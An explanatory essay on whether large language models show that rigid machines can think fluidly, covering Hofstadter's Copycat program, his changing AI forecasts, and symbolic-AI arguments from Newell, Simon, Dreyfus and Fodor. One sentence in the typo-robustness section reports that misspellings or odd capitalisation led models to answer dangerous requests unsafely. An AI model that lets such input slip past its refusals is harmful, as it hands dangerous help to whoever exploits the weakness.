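# Do large language models show that rigid machines can think fluidly? The symbolic–connectionist debate and shifting forecasts of human-level AI

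## What it means for a rigid system to be fluid

One description of artificial intelligence, much older than today's technology, is the attempt to get flexible behaviour out of inflexible machines. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim in the 2023 interview *Doug Hofstadter* that the goal was "to make rigid systems act fluid". He had expected this to take hundreds of years, and large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, surprised him. Researchers disagree about whether those models have reached the goal, partly because they disagree about what the goal was.

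Hofstadter was thinking of the computers of about 1960, when he learned to program as a teenager. The slightest typing error ruined a program. The programmer might have to run it many times just to find the faults, and once it worked, it did what he had typed, which was not always what he wanted. A rigid system, in this sense, is a machine that follows exact instructions and fails when its input differs from what those instructions were written to handle. Fluid behaviour means adapting concepts sensibly to new, vague or unexpected situations, as a shop assistant does when a customer asks for "one of those rubber things, for the sink".

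Fluent output is not enough to make a rigid system fluid. In the mid-1960s Hofstadter wrote a program that took random paths through a network of syntax rules and inserted random nouns, verbs and adverbs where the grammar required them. Some of the sentences were long and funny, and a few sounded almost meaningful. But Hofstadter told Kim that the words were not connected to anything in the world.

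### One small task, two kinds of machine

A programmer can write the regular rule for English plurals in a few lines: turn a final "y" after a consonant into "ies", add "es" after "s", "x", "ch" or "sh", and otherwise add "s". Such a program belongs to symbolic AI, which builds programs from human-readable symbols (discrete items that each stand for something and can be combined) and explicit rules for manipulating them.

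*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network as a set of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit's activity depends on the weighted sum of the activity of the units that feed into it, and a learning procedure adjusts the weights until the network produces suitable outputs. Connectionism is the view that thought arises in such networks.

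In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko devised a test of whether speakers have a general grasp of the plural or only remember particular words. She showed children a creature called a "wug", then two of them, and asked for the missing word. A child who answers "wugs" cannot be repeating a word heard before. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, gave a written version, with invented words such as "sottle" and "nandy", to six language models and to 160 people, forty in each of four languages. In English, the Mistral model produced the target plural 100% of the time and the people 84.8%, with typing slips accounting for some of their errors. Only BERT, an older kind of model that fills in blanks, failed in every language.

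This result is weaker evidence for networks than it looks, because the experimenters chose words that follow regular patterns and marked the answers by rule. The few lines of code above ought to score 100% in English too. The mistakes are more informative. Given "sungus", some people and some models wrote "sungi", presumably on the pattern of "fungus" and "fungi". Pantelidou and colleagues marked that as wrong, and the rule program would never write it, because it stores no other words that a new one could resemble. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested the same question with invented adjectives such as "pepulative", which could become "pepulativity" or "pepulativeness". The study compared the choices of GPT-J, an open language model, with those of a program that applies rules and a program that goes by similar known words, and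 found evidence that GPT-J generalizes by analogy.

If a rule-based program needs the word "two" and receives "tow", it stops or returns nonsense unless somebody foresaw that misspelling and wrote a rule for it. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how such errors affect language models. The study tested 18 open models, none larger than 13 billion weights, on reading, reasoning, mathematics and translation tasks in twelve languages. It added errors that human typists make: a neighbouring key, an extra letter, a missing letter, or two letters swapped. It left numbers unchanged so that an error could not alter a sum. With one error for every ten words, the average scores of the models trained to follow instructions fell by about 4 to 10 per cent of their value on clean text. Scores fell further with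 more errors, especially in mathematics, where the Gemma models dropped from around 48 to 33 with four errors for every ten words.

Zhao and colleagues treat these losses as a weakness, which is fair from the standpoint of anyone deploying a chatbot. Still, the models' gradual decline is striking compared with a computer that a single wrong character could defeat. These models were also small, and *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 tolerated misspellings best and came close to human readers. The tolerance is oddly uneven, though. Griffiths and colleagues point to cases where misspellings or unusual capitals led models to respond unsafely to dangerous requests.

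### From text to the next token

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. If the text so far is "I saw", software first splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector for each token, which is a long list of numbers that nobody chooses by hand.

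The vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer in a transformer, the design that nearly all such models share, does two jobs. A step called attention lets the vector at each position take in information from earlier positions, so that the vector for "saw" can come to reflect that the subject was "I". A small network then transforms each vector separately. All of this is multiplication, addition and a few fixed functions. After the last layer the model computes a score *s* for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

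p(token *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next one. Within each pass, signals travel only from input to output, which surprised Hofstadter more than any other feature of these models.

Training runs the same network on text where the next token is already known. The weights start random, and nobody enters a rule of grammar at any stage. If the network gives probability *p* to the token that came next, its error is −log *p*, which is about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01 and about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5. Backpropagation calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error, and the software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that does. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then usually train the model further to follow instructions.

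Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, examined the choice between "a" and "an". It is a good test because the choice depends on sound rather than spelling ("an hour", "a university"), and a text model never hears anything. In three small models, they looked for a single direction in the space of token vectors that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest. They fitted it only on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on the exceptions. It sorted 41 of 41 correctly in one model, 39 of 41 in another and 49 of 50 in the last. When they removed that direction from the vectors, a new classifier did no better than chance on ordinary words, so the information was concentrated in that direction.

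Kim and Lee also showed that the models use this direction. They made up tokens that occur in no text, gave them vectors that differed only along this direction, and asked the models for a translation that needed an article. Moving a made-up token from the consonant end to the vowel end shifted the models' preference from "a" to "an". The model has to choose the article before it produces the noun, and its internal state at that point already contains a prediction of the noun. When Kim and Lee altered the part of that prediction that represents the noun's sound, the article switched in roughly 84 to 90 per cent of cases at the most sensitive layers.

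So training produced something that behaves like a rule and extends to words no one has ever used. Kim and Lee avoid calling it a symbolic rule, and their experiments could not settle whether it is one. When they asked the models outright whether a made-up noun began with a vowel sound, the answers followed the direction only weakly and inconsistently, whereas human speakers use the same knowledge of a word's sound for both tasks.

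### Two traditions

Symbolic programs and neural networks are about equally old. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of idealised neurons in 1943. By 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems of mathematical logic by manipulating symbols, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron, a network that learned its weights from examples. Symbolic programs were more successful over the next few decades. In the 1970s and 1980s, medicine and business adopted expert systems, which encoded a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, but these proved expensive to maintain and brittle outside their narrow subjects. Interest in connectionism revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with intermediate layers. Faster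 chips and more data later made networks with many layers practical, an approach called deep learning, and one such network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017. Griffiths and colleagues observe that the basic idea of a neural network stayed the same throughout this period, while the size, training and architecture of the networks changed enormously.

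### Three claims in one phrase

"Make rigid systems act fluid" can express at least three different claims:

- (a) Exact hardware can produce flexible behaviour.
- (b) Programs made of explicit symbols and rules can be made flexible.
- (c) Flexible concepts can emerge from many small operations, none of which means anything by itself.

A language model is good evidence that rigid hardware can support flexible behavior. It runs on chips that execute exact instructions, as the computers of 1960 did, and one wrong character in the code that multiplies its vectors can still make the whole program fail. Given the same weights and the same text, the arithmetic yields the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences when a chip adds numbers in a different order. Answers vary mainly because the software draws tokens at random from those probabilities. The computation beneath the text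 is still rigid, but users don't see it. Anyone who counts coping with a typo or inflecting a new word as flexible should accept that exact hardware can do it. This was never in dispute, though. Even when Hofstadter thought human-level AI was infinitely remote, he saw no reason in principle why computers could not rival human intelligence.

The same model is poor evidence about explicit rules. Programmers wrote the code for splitting the text, the layer arithmetic and the training procedure, but none of it contains rules about plurals or articles. The model's success therefore cannot show whether hand-written rules become fluid once there are enough of them. That was the hope behind much symbolic AI and Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, the claim that manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The model does show that another approach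 got a long way without such rules, but Griffiths and colleagues qualify even that. Language models get symbols that nobody programmed from their training data, because human language, computer code and mathematics are all products of symbolic systems. Developers also use symbolic checkers to verify answers during later training.

The models matter most for the claim about emergence. No single multiplication in Kim and Lee's models has anything to do with vowels. The distinction appears only in the pattern across a whole vector and takes effect only through later layers. This is the kind of emergence the claim describes, although "concept" is a strong word for a feature that chooses between "a" and "an". What emerges may also be a kind of symbol. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the internal vectors of a wide range of models approximately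 fit the tensor product representation, a known scheme for encoding symbolic structure. The scheme combines a vector for a role, such as the subject of a sentence, with a vector for whatever fills it. Based on this approximate fit, the paper rejects both the view that networks let us drop symbols from theories of the mind and the view that a successful network is just a symbol system in another material.

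Much here depends on the level at which a system is described. Griffiths and colleagues borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure and representations it uses to solve it, and the physical stuff that carries out the procedure. Claim (a) is about physical stuff, while (b) and (c) are mostly about procedure. Griffiths and colleagues favour the view that symbols describe the problem well and networks increasingly describe the procedure. On that view, a person can agree that English has a rule for "an" and still doubt that anything in a speaker's head, or in a machine, looks the rule up.

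People who accept all these facts still divide into roughly four camps. The first, which includes Hofstadter's own research, holds that concepts are patterns that emerge from great numbers of small, rigid, mindless operations. The second holds that thought requires explicit symbols that can be recombined, and rules that apply to them regardless of their content, even if a network implements both. The third holds that training can give a network everything the symbols were supposed to supply, with no symbolic machinery built in. The fourth is more sceptical. It accepts that the models are fluent but denies that they form abstractions, or apply them in unfamiliar situations, the way people do.

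## Hofstadter's theory of fluid concepts and his change of mind

Hofstadter developed his version of the first position decades before language models existed. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* approaches it through a theorem in logic. Between 1910 and 1913, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead published *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive all of mathematics from logic. Russell knew that self-reference led to contradictions, so he designed the system to keep its statements from referring to themselves. Around 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel got around this restriction by assigning numbers to the system's symbols and formulas. Statements about numbers could then also be read as statements about formulas, and Gödel constructed one that, read the second way, means "This statement has no proof."

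Hofstadter told Kim that this reminded him of the brain. At one level a brain is a collection of molecules obeying the laws of chemistry, and at another it perceives the world and has a model of itself. Perception doesn't appear in the laws of chemistry, just as proofs don't appear in the rules of arithmetic. The second level exists only when the parts form the right kind of pattern.

This allows for flexible machines. Mind Matters (2019), summarising the book, describes an intelligent program as a stack of hardware and software levels with symbols at the top. Each level has to connect with the one directly below but needs no information about what happens further down. The levels can also differ in character. A person's neurons may all work perfectly while the person gets a sum wrong or mixes up two names. Similarly, a computer's circuits could execute every instruction exactly while the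 concepts they support stay vague and shift with the context.

Hofstadter (1982) applied this argument to the AI of the day in *Artificial Intelligence: Subcognition as Computation*, a technical report he later published as the essay "Waking Up from the Boolean Dream". The essay's title refers to George Boole, who in 1854 presented his algebra of true and false as the laws of thought. Herbert Simon had remarked that everything interesting in cognition happens on timescales longer than a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognise your mother. Hofstadter claimed instead that the interesting part was the recognising, and that the logical steps people can report afterwards were a product of it. *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, a later online discussion of his career, repeats a newspaper's account of his view in the 1980s that AI had copied logic and deduction while neglecting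 what goes on beneath them, and needed to be "stood on its head".

In *Copycat*, her dissertation under Hofstadter, Melanie Mitchell (1990) illustrates what logic-based programs miss by asking who was the First Lady of Britain in the 1980s. A program that defines a First Lady as the wife of the president can only reply that Britain had none. A person might suggest Denis Thatcher, the prime minister's husband. "President" has slipped to "prime minister" and "wife" to "husband", because those concepts play the same roles in the British case. A programmer could add a rule for countries with female prime ministers, but would have to foresee every such case.

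Hofstadter did not see word statistics as a solution either. A program that chooses words by their usual neighbours might produce "Denis Thatcher" if its texts already contained the joke. In Hofstadter's theory, the answer has to come from concepts of a president and a spouse that correspond to things in the world.

### How Copycat works

Hofstadter began developing Copycat in 1983, and Mitchell built the working program with him. It solves puzzles about strings of letters, such as "If 'abc' changes to 'abd', what should 'ijk' change to?" Nearly everyone answers "ijl", because they see the change as replacing the rightmost letter with its successor in the alphabet. Replacing the last letter with "d" would give "ijd", but almost nobody likes that answer.

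In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter and Mitchell (2012) use a harder puzzle to explain what they mean by fluidity. If "aabc" changes to "aabd", how should "ijkk" change? Literally replacing the last letter with its successor gives "ijkl", which ignores the doubled "k". Most people prefer "ijll", which they reach by letting the concept of a letter slip to that of a group of letters. A few also notice the doubled "a". They match it with the doubled "k" at the opposite end, read the second string backwards and answer "hjkk".

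Reading "ijk" backwards in the first puzzle would be just as flexible, but the resulting answer, "hjk", seems bizarre because nothing in that puzzle suggests reversing anything. For Hofstadter and Mitchell, then, a fluid system bends a rule only when the situation gives it a reason to.

Copycat has a permanent store of about 60 concepts, called the Slipnet. It includes the letters of the alphabet, "successor", "predecessor", "leftmost", "rightmost", "group" and "opposite". Links of varying length join related concepts, and a shorter link makes it easier for one concept to slip into the other. A concept's activation rises when the program finds an instance of it, spreads to neighbouring concepts and then fades.

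The lengths change during a run because the label on a link is itself a concept. "Opposite" labels the link between "left" and "right" as well as the one between "successor" and "predecessor". If the program discovers a pair of opposites in a puzzle, "opposite" becomes active and all the links with that label shrink. A discovery about left and right therefore makes it easier to swap successors for predecessors. Hofstadter and Mitchell also gave each concept a fixed depth, with "opposite" deeper than "successor" and "successor" deeper than "a". Deep concepts stay active longer and resist slipping.

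The letters sit in a Workspace, which at first records only which letter each one is and which letters are at the ends of their strings. The program then builds bonds between neighbouring letters, groups of bonded letters, and bridges between letters or groups that play similar parts in different strings. Rival structures compete, and a new one may destroy an old one.

Small pieces of code called codelets do all this work. Mitchell lists 24 types. To build a bond, for example, a scout codelet first checks whether there is any reason for one in a given place. If so, a second codelet calculates how strong the bond would be, and a third tries to build it, competing with any existing structures that conflict with it. Codelets wait in a pool called the Coderack, and the program picks the next one at random, weighted by urgency score.

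Hofstadter and Mitchell defend random choice at length, since it seems an odd basis for intelligence. Suppose that a hundred codelets with an urgency of 1 would all advance one reading of a puzzle, and a single codelet with an urgency of 50 would advance another. If the program always ran the most urgent codelet, a steady supply of urgent ones could keep the other hundred from ever running. A random draw weighted by urgency picks one of the hundred two times out of three. Each line of thought therefore advances at a speed roughly proportional to its support, without a central controller.

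The amount of randomness depends on a variable called temperature. It starts at 100, falls as the program builds strong structures that fit together, and rises again when they break. Suppose a codelet is choosing between two objects, one with twice the weight of the other. At a middling temperature, it is twice as likely to choose the heavier object. At a high temperature the odds are nearly even, and at a low one it is far more than twice as likely to choose the heavier object. Raising each weight to a power would have the same effect. A power of ¼ turns odds of 2 to 1 into about 1.2 to 1, while a power of 4 turns them into 16 to 1.

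Mitchell compares this with a known result about a gambler playing a slot machine with two arms and unknown payoffs. The best strategy favours the better-looking arm more and more heavily as evidence accumulates, but never abandons the other completely. Copycat faces something like a machine with many more arms, and the number changes as it plays.

### What should xyz change to?

If "abc" changes to "abd", what does "xyz" change to? The obvious approach fails, because "z" has no successor. Most people go round to the start of the alphabet and answer "xya". Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, explains that she and Hofstadter deliberately made this answer impossible for Copycat, since they wanted to model how people deal with getting stuck. The route to the most interesting answer goes roughly like this:

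1. Codelets notice that each string runs in alphabetical order, and they describe the change from "abc" to "abd" as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor".
2. Bridges form between "a" and "x" and between "c" and "z", because these letters have the same positions in their strings.
3. The program looks for the successor of "z" and finds none, so it has to see the puzzle differently.
4. A codelet may notice that "a" is the first letter of the alphabet and "z" the last. A bridge between them requires "first" to slip to "last" and "leftmost" to slip to "rightmost".
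5. Both of these slippages join opposites, so "opposite" becomes active and the link between "successor" and "predecessor" shrinks.
6. "C" now corresponds to "x", and the rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor". The answer is "wyz".

An easier solution is for the program to describe the original change as "replace the rightmost letter by a d" and answer "xyd". Mitchell finds this more reasonable here than "ijd" was in the first puzzle, since the better rule can't be applied to "xyz". But it abandons the idea of moving one step along the alphabet, which was the most general thing about the change. "Wyz" keeps that idea. "Abc" is at the beginning of the alphabet, and the letter farthest from that end, c, moves one step farther away to become d. "Xyz" is at the other end, and its farthest letter, x, moves one step farther away to become w.

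Mitchell published the answer counts for a puzzle with a similar hidden solution, in which the string to change is "mrrjjj". Most people answer "mrrkkk". However, the groups in "mrrjjj" have lengths of 1, 2 and 3, so "abd" could correspond to lengths of 1, 2 and 4, which gives "mrrjjjj". In 1,000 runs, Copycat gave "mrrkkk" 705 times and "mrrjjjj" only 42 times. The average final temperature was 43 for the common answer and 21 for the rare one, which means that the program interpreted the puzzle more coherently when it found the deeper solution. Long after adding temperature to the program, Hofstadter and Mitchell noticed that it could serve as a measure of an answer's quality.

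One of the runs that ended in "mrrjjjj" involved a lot of luck. The temperature had dropped to 53 when a poor rule, "replace the rightmost letter by D", defeated a better one by chance, and the temperature rose back to 58. Later the program treated the single "m" as a group with one member, which it rarely does. That made the pattern of lengths visible, and the run finished at a temperature of 11.

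Copycat fits Hofstadter's description of a fluid system well, but it works only in a tiny world that its designers arranged. They chose the 60 concepts and gave "opposite" its high depth because deep concepts had turned out to matter in many kinds of situation. The program learns nothing from one run to the next. It assumes that exactly one letter has changed in the example, which Mitchell admits severely limits the puzzles it can solve. In 2001 she wrote that nobody had yet shown the approach would work in realistic situations needing many more concepts. She expected it to, citing related programs that dealt with objects on a café table and with typeface design, but these also worked in small worlds.

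### Chess, Chopin and Google

While he was developing this theory, Hofstadter also made predictions about other people's machines. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* ends with a list of ten questions and speculations about AI, one of which asks whether there will be chess programs that can beat anyone. He answered that there might be, but that they would have general intelligence and not just play chess. Mitchell's 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, traces this idea to his friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion. Hearst had argued that experts recognise kinds of position at a glance, and he thought that no program could reach their level by searching through moves. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue used search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter later called his prediction "dead wrong".

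At first the mistake did not trouble him much. He compared chess to arithmetic, which had also turned out to be more mechanical than people once supposed. He felt differently about music. He had also speculated in the book that a program would have to live in the world and feel things before it could write music like Chopin's, and he said he would have staked his life on that.

David Cope's program EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence) analysed a composer's works and recombined their stylistic elements into new pieces. Hofstadter played one of its mazurkas "in the style of Chopin" and found it coherent enough to disturb him deeply. At the Eastman School of Music he had a pianist play one mazurka by EMI and a little-known one by Chopin, then asked the audience which was which. Many of the music faculty got it wrong. One listener thought the real Chopin piece had charm but lacked Chopin's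 invention. Cope later wrote a companion program for prose. *Essay in the Style of Douglas Hofstadter* describes how it recombined *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and another of his books into some 25 new "Hofstadter articles".

A blind comparison of two short pieces doesn't show that EMI composed as well as Chopin, and the program had Chopin's own music to work from. But Hofstadter had predicted that nothing without a life of its own could come close to fooling such an audience. He organised symposia on the prospect of superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and Stanford in 2000.

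In May 2014 Hofstadter spoke to about twenty Google engineers at a meeting that Mitchell describes in her book. "I am terrified," he told them. Several of the engineers had gone into AI after reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and Mitchell thought they looked mystified. His main fear was that intelligence, creativity and perhaps even consciousness would prove easy to produce with what he called a "bag of tricks", not that machines would be dangerous. If a small chip could match minds like Bach's and Chopin's, he told Mitchell, it would destroy his sense of what humanity was about.

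Hofstadter continued to say publicly that this had not happened. In "The Shallowness of Google Translate", published in *The Atlantic* in January 2018, he tested the service on a passage about a couple who own two of everything. It translated "his car and her car" as "sa voiture et sa voiture", because French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner. Any human translator who understood the point would have expressed it another way. Hofstadter concluded that the software processed text without understanding it. He still thought that a machine could understand language in principle, but that this was a long way off.

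He made a similar criticism of GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in *The Economist* in June 2022. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked it questions such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. It answered October 2016. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea. The test shows what GPT-3 did by default, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model could tell absurd questions from sensible ones, because a system trained to continue text will tend to give an absurd question an equally absurd answer.

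### What he said in 2023

The conversation with Kim came out a year later, at the end of June 2023. Hofstadter had once estimated that it would take hundreds of years for anything even remotely like a human mind to begin to approach the human level. He had never imagined computers rivalling people, let alone overtaking them. His doubts began with systems that appeared "maybe 20 years ago", and he went on to list Deep Blue, the programs that beat leading Go players, machine translation and machines that write poetry.

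He now thought that AI might soon eclipse humanity, but he was unsure how soon. "Some part of me says five years, some part of me says 20 years," he told Kim, and another part had no idea. He was talking about when AI would surpass people, and he did not define human-level AI. He did not claim that this had already happened, since the systems of 2023 still made too many mistakes for anyone to call them more intelligent than people.

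He would never have expected deep thinking to come out of signals that flow only one way within each pass, and he said this just showed he was naive. His surprise also made him suspect that the human mind was less mysterious than he had believed when he wrote his books.

Hofstadter gave Kim an argument from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for taking the models' words seriously. On this view, symbols have meaning when they track something in the real world consistently over a long time. The words in his own sentence generator of the 1960s had tracked nothing. ChatGPT's words mostly did, although he had recently seen it "prove" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which is false for *n* = 1. He reasoned that if the words have meaning, there are ideas behind them, and that ideas imply thinking, which implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew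 how far down it the systems were.

The first step is the best supported. A model that regularly gives correct answers about geography is using place names in a way that corresponds to places. But the correspondence may be secondhand. David Brooks, who interviewed Hofstadter for *The New York Times* that July, objected that the models were piggybacking on the thoughts of people who had actually experienced the world. Hofstadter's criterion leaves open whether a secondhand correspondence counts. The later steps depend on his broader view that consciousness comes in degrees, from a bee up to an adult human. Someone who rejects that view could accept that the words have meaning without accepting the later steps.

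Hofstadter had learned from chess and EMI that a machine could produce results he associated with a whole mind without having one. A sceptic can therefore also object that a language model's fluent answers don't show that it has a mind. Hofstadter could reply that the new systems do many things, whereas Deep Blue only played chess. He told Brooks that by intelligence he had always meant finding the essence of a complicated situation, usually by analogy. He said that AI could not do this reliably two years earlier but was now doing it all the time.

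But in the same month as Brooks's column, he published an essay in *The Atlantic*, "Gödel, Escher, Bach, and AI", which sounds much more like his earlier criticism. A reader had got GPT-4 to explain, in Hofstadter's voice, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter found the result generic and pompous, and nothing like his own account. He was baffled that intelligent people wanted such systems to write for them.

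### Reversal, or an old fear made public?

The simplest explanation is that Hofstadter changed his mind. In 2018 and 2022 he denied that the leading systems understood anything, but in 2023 he said he was forced to assign meaning to their words. He also told Kim that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, which suggests that his new opinions were not ones he had held all along.

There is also a good case that Hofstadter's fear long predated its publicity. Nine years earlier, he had told a room of engineers that he was terrified. *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025) describes a still earlier essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", which Hofstadter wrote in about 1993. In it he asked whether intelligent machines descended from human work would count as "us" in the way that distant great-grandchildren would. A few years later he changed the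 date in the title to 2093, and in 2025 he told Horgan that he was wondering whether to change it again, to 2033.

The interval had gone from 500 years to about 100 and then to eight. Hofstadter did not mean the last figure as a forecast, and in the same answer he said he could not give a time frame. But the first revision came in the 1990s, long before ChatGPT. It is also hard to reconcile with his claim to have expected hundreds of years, unless he means an estimate he had begun to doubt by then.

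So his fear was old, but his judgement of existing systems changed quickly, between the middle of 2022 and the middle of 2023. Until then he could worry about where AI was going and take comfort in showing how little the current systems understood. The *Atlantic* essay shows that he had not entirely given up that comfort. A person can believe that a system has ideas and also that it writes badly, but he did not explain how the two judgements fitted together. By 2025 he was comparing humanity to a driver who speeds up in thick fog.

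Hofstadter's testimony is most useful as evidence that he was surprised. He had a detailed theory of what intelligence required, and systems built without regard to it did things he had not expected in his lifetime. That counts somewhat against his theory, however those systems work internally.

### Did the models prove him right?

The general claim in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that mindless parts can add up to flexible thought, has held up, as Kim and Lee's experiments with "a" and "an" already suggested. This is only a modest success, because anyone who thinks the brain is a physical object already believes the claim.

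Hofstadter had also made a stronger claim when writing about Deep Blue and other machines. He said he could easily imagine thought in silicon, but did not expect full human intelligence to come from anything with a much simpler architecture than a brain. Transformers challenge this claim because their design is simple and most of their complexity is in the learned weights. Whether they refute it depends on how close they come to full human intelligence. In 2023, Hofstadter thought they had not yet reached it.

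The mechanisms in Copycat did not contribute to this success. Developers do not give a language model a set of concepts with depths and distances, a pool of competing codelets, or a procedure for building an interpretation and tearing it down when a better one appears. The software that runs the model has a setting called temperature, which divides the scores for possible next tokens before they become probabilities. A developer or user usually chooses its value, whereas Copycat lowers its own temperature as its interpretation of the puzzle becomes more coherent.

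Language models and the Slipnet have some similarities at a more abstract level. Hofstadter and Mitchell thought the Slipnet differed from neural networks because it was elastic: the distances between concepts change to suit a puzzle and then return to normal. They knew of nothing comparable in the networks of their time, which adapted by changing their weights permanently. A language model keeps its weights fixed while it is in use, and attention adjusts the vector for each word to its surroundings. Those adjustments don't carry over to the next conversation. This at least resembles the elasticity they wanted, and it came from training instead of from a theory of analogy.

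Language models have undermined the idea that a machine needs parts like Copycat's to be flexible across a wide range of tasks. But Copycat may still be right about people. Hofstadter and Mitchell were trying to explain how humans see that two situations are alike, and a machine that does this in a different way doesn't settle how humans do it.

Hofstadter and Mitchell also thought that neural networks could not have conceptual slippage. In some networks a single unit represents each concept, so the concept has no cloud of neighbours to slip into. In others a concept is a pattern spread over many units, with no definite centre to jump from or to. Language models are mostly of the second kind. If one of them does slip from "successor" to "predecessor" when a puzzle requires it, then either slippage doesn't need definite centres or training has produced some. If training has produced them,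 the concepts that have them are already close to being symbols.

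## The case that thought needs explicit symbols

A long tradition holds that every mind needs explicit symbols, which language models lack, at least in the code their programmers wrote. The best-known statement of this view is the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Newell and Simon put forward in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They meant it as a scientific claim that could turn out to be false. One of the theories they modeled it on was the germ theory of disease, which identifies the kind of cause to look for and leaves the details to later work.

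### What Newell and Simon claimed

Newell and Simon define a physical symbol system as one that contains symbols, which are physical patterns; expressions, which are structures made of symbols; and processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. A seat number in an airline's computer designates a seat because the program uses the number to decide whether to sell that seat again. An expression can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out.

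The hypothesis makes two claims about such systems:

- Sufficiency: any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised to show general intelligence.
- Necessity: anything that shows general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system.

They used "general intelligence" to mean intelligence of human range, in which behaviour suits the system's ends and adapts to the situation. The claims of necessity and sufficiency can fail separately. An intelligent network with no symbols would refute necessity but not sufficiency. Decades of disappointing symbolic programs would count against sufficiency but could never refute it, since the next program might work.

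As evidence for sufficiency, Newell and Simon pointed to twenty years of programs. Researchers had started with well-defined tasks such as puzzles, games and scheduling, then moved on to visual scenes, speech and writing code. Chess programs had gone from playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. Newell and Simon saw no sign of a limit yet. As evidence for necessity, they turned to psychology. They had drawn on transcripts of people thinking aloud for many of the ideas behind their General Problem Solver, a program meant to separate problem-solving methods from knowledge of any one task.

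This evidence looks weaker now. Many programs that each do one thing don't show that a single program could do everything, and someone who talks through a logic puzzle is already using words, so the transcript was bound to look symbolic. Newell and Simon also counted the lack of a specific rival theory in their favour. They argued that nobody had shown that the mechanisms proposed by behaviourism or Gestalt psychology could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. They could not make that argument today, because a transformer is a fully specified mechanism that handles many complex tasks.

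Newell and Simon say that general-purpose computers closely resemble physical symbol systems. Language models run on these computers, but that alone doesn't make the models evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, because the hypothesis is about how an intelligent machine is organised. A language model supports it only if some of what the model computes designates things and combines into expressions.

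### Dreyfus and the trouble with rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this programme in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought its supporters had mistaken how beginners work for how experts work. A learner driver may follow a rule about when to change gear, while an experienced driver listens to the engine, feels the hill and changes gear without consulting a rule. Adding more rules doesn't close the gap, because every rule has exceptions, and recognising which exceptions matter takes the common sense the rules were supposed to replace.

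Expert systems gave him good evidence. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to recommend antibiotics for bacterial infections. In 1984 John McCarthy, one of the founders of symbolic AI, said that for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of diarrhoea long before then. MYCIN had no rule about keeping the patient alive during treatment because doctors already know they need to do that.

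McCarthy, unlike Dreyfus, concluded that programs needed common sense written out in logic. In the same year, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write it out by hand. Its staff entered millions of facts and rules over the following decades but did not produce a machine with ordinary common sense. Dreyfus's criticism has held up fairly well here, since the first programs with passable common sense across many subjects were language models, and nobody wrote out their common sense by hand. His broader claim, that no set of formal rules could ever capture such skills, has held up less well, because the arithmetic inside a language model is a set of formal rules, though none of those rules is about a subject such as gears or cholera.

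### The argument from systematicity

The symbolic view of thought could still be right even if hand-written rules fail. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that a symbol system can have its rules wired in instead of written out, but must explicitly represent the structure of the data it works on. They conceded that rule-based programs were brittle, but blamed this on the general lack of intelligence in current programs, and suggested that a better program could apply a rule to the degree that its conditions held. They were dismissive of the idea that concepts emerge from below. They quoted Hofstadter's comparison of patterns in the brain to teams of ants and called it "ants in the stomach of the ghost in the machine".

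Their own argument goes like this:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Structured representations explain this, because the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement.
3. A network either lacks such representations, and then can't explain systematicity, or has them, and then merely implements a symbol system.
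4. So connectionism is not a rival theory of thought. At best, it describes the machinery that thought runs on.

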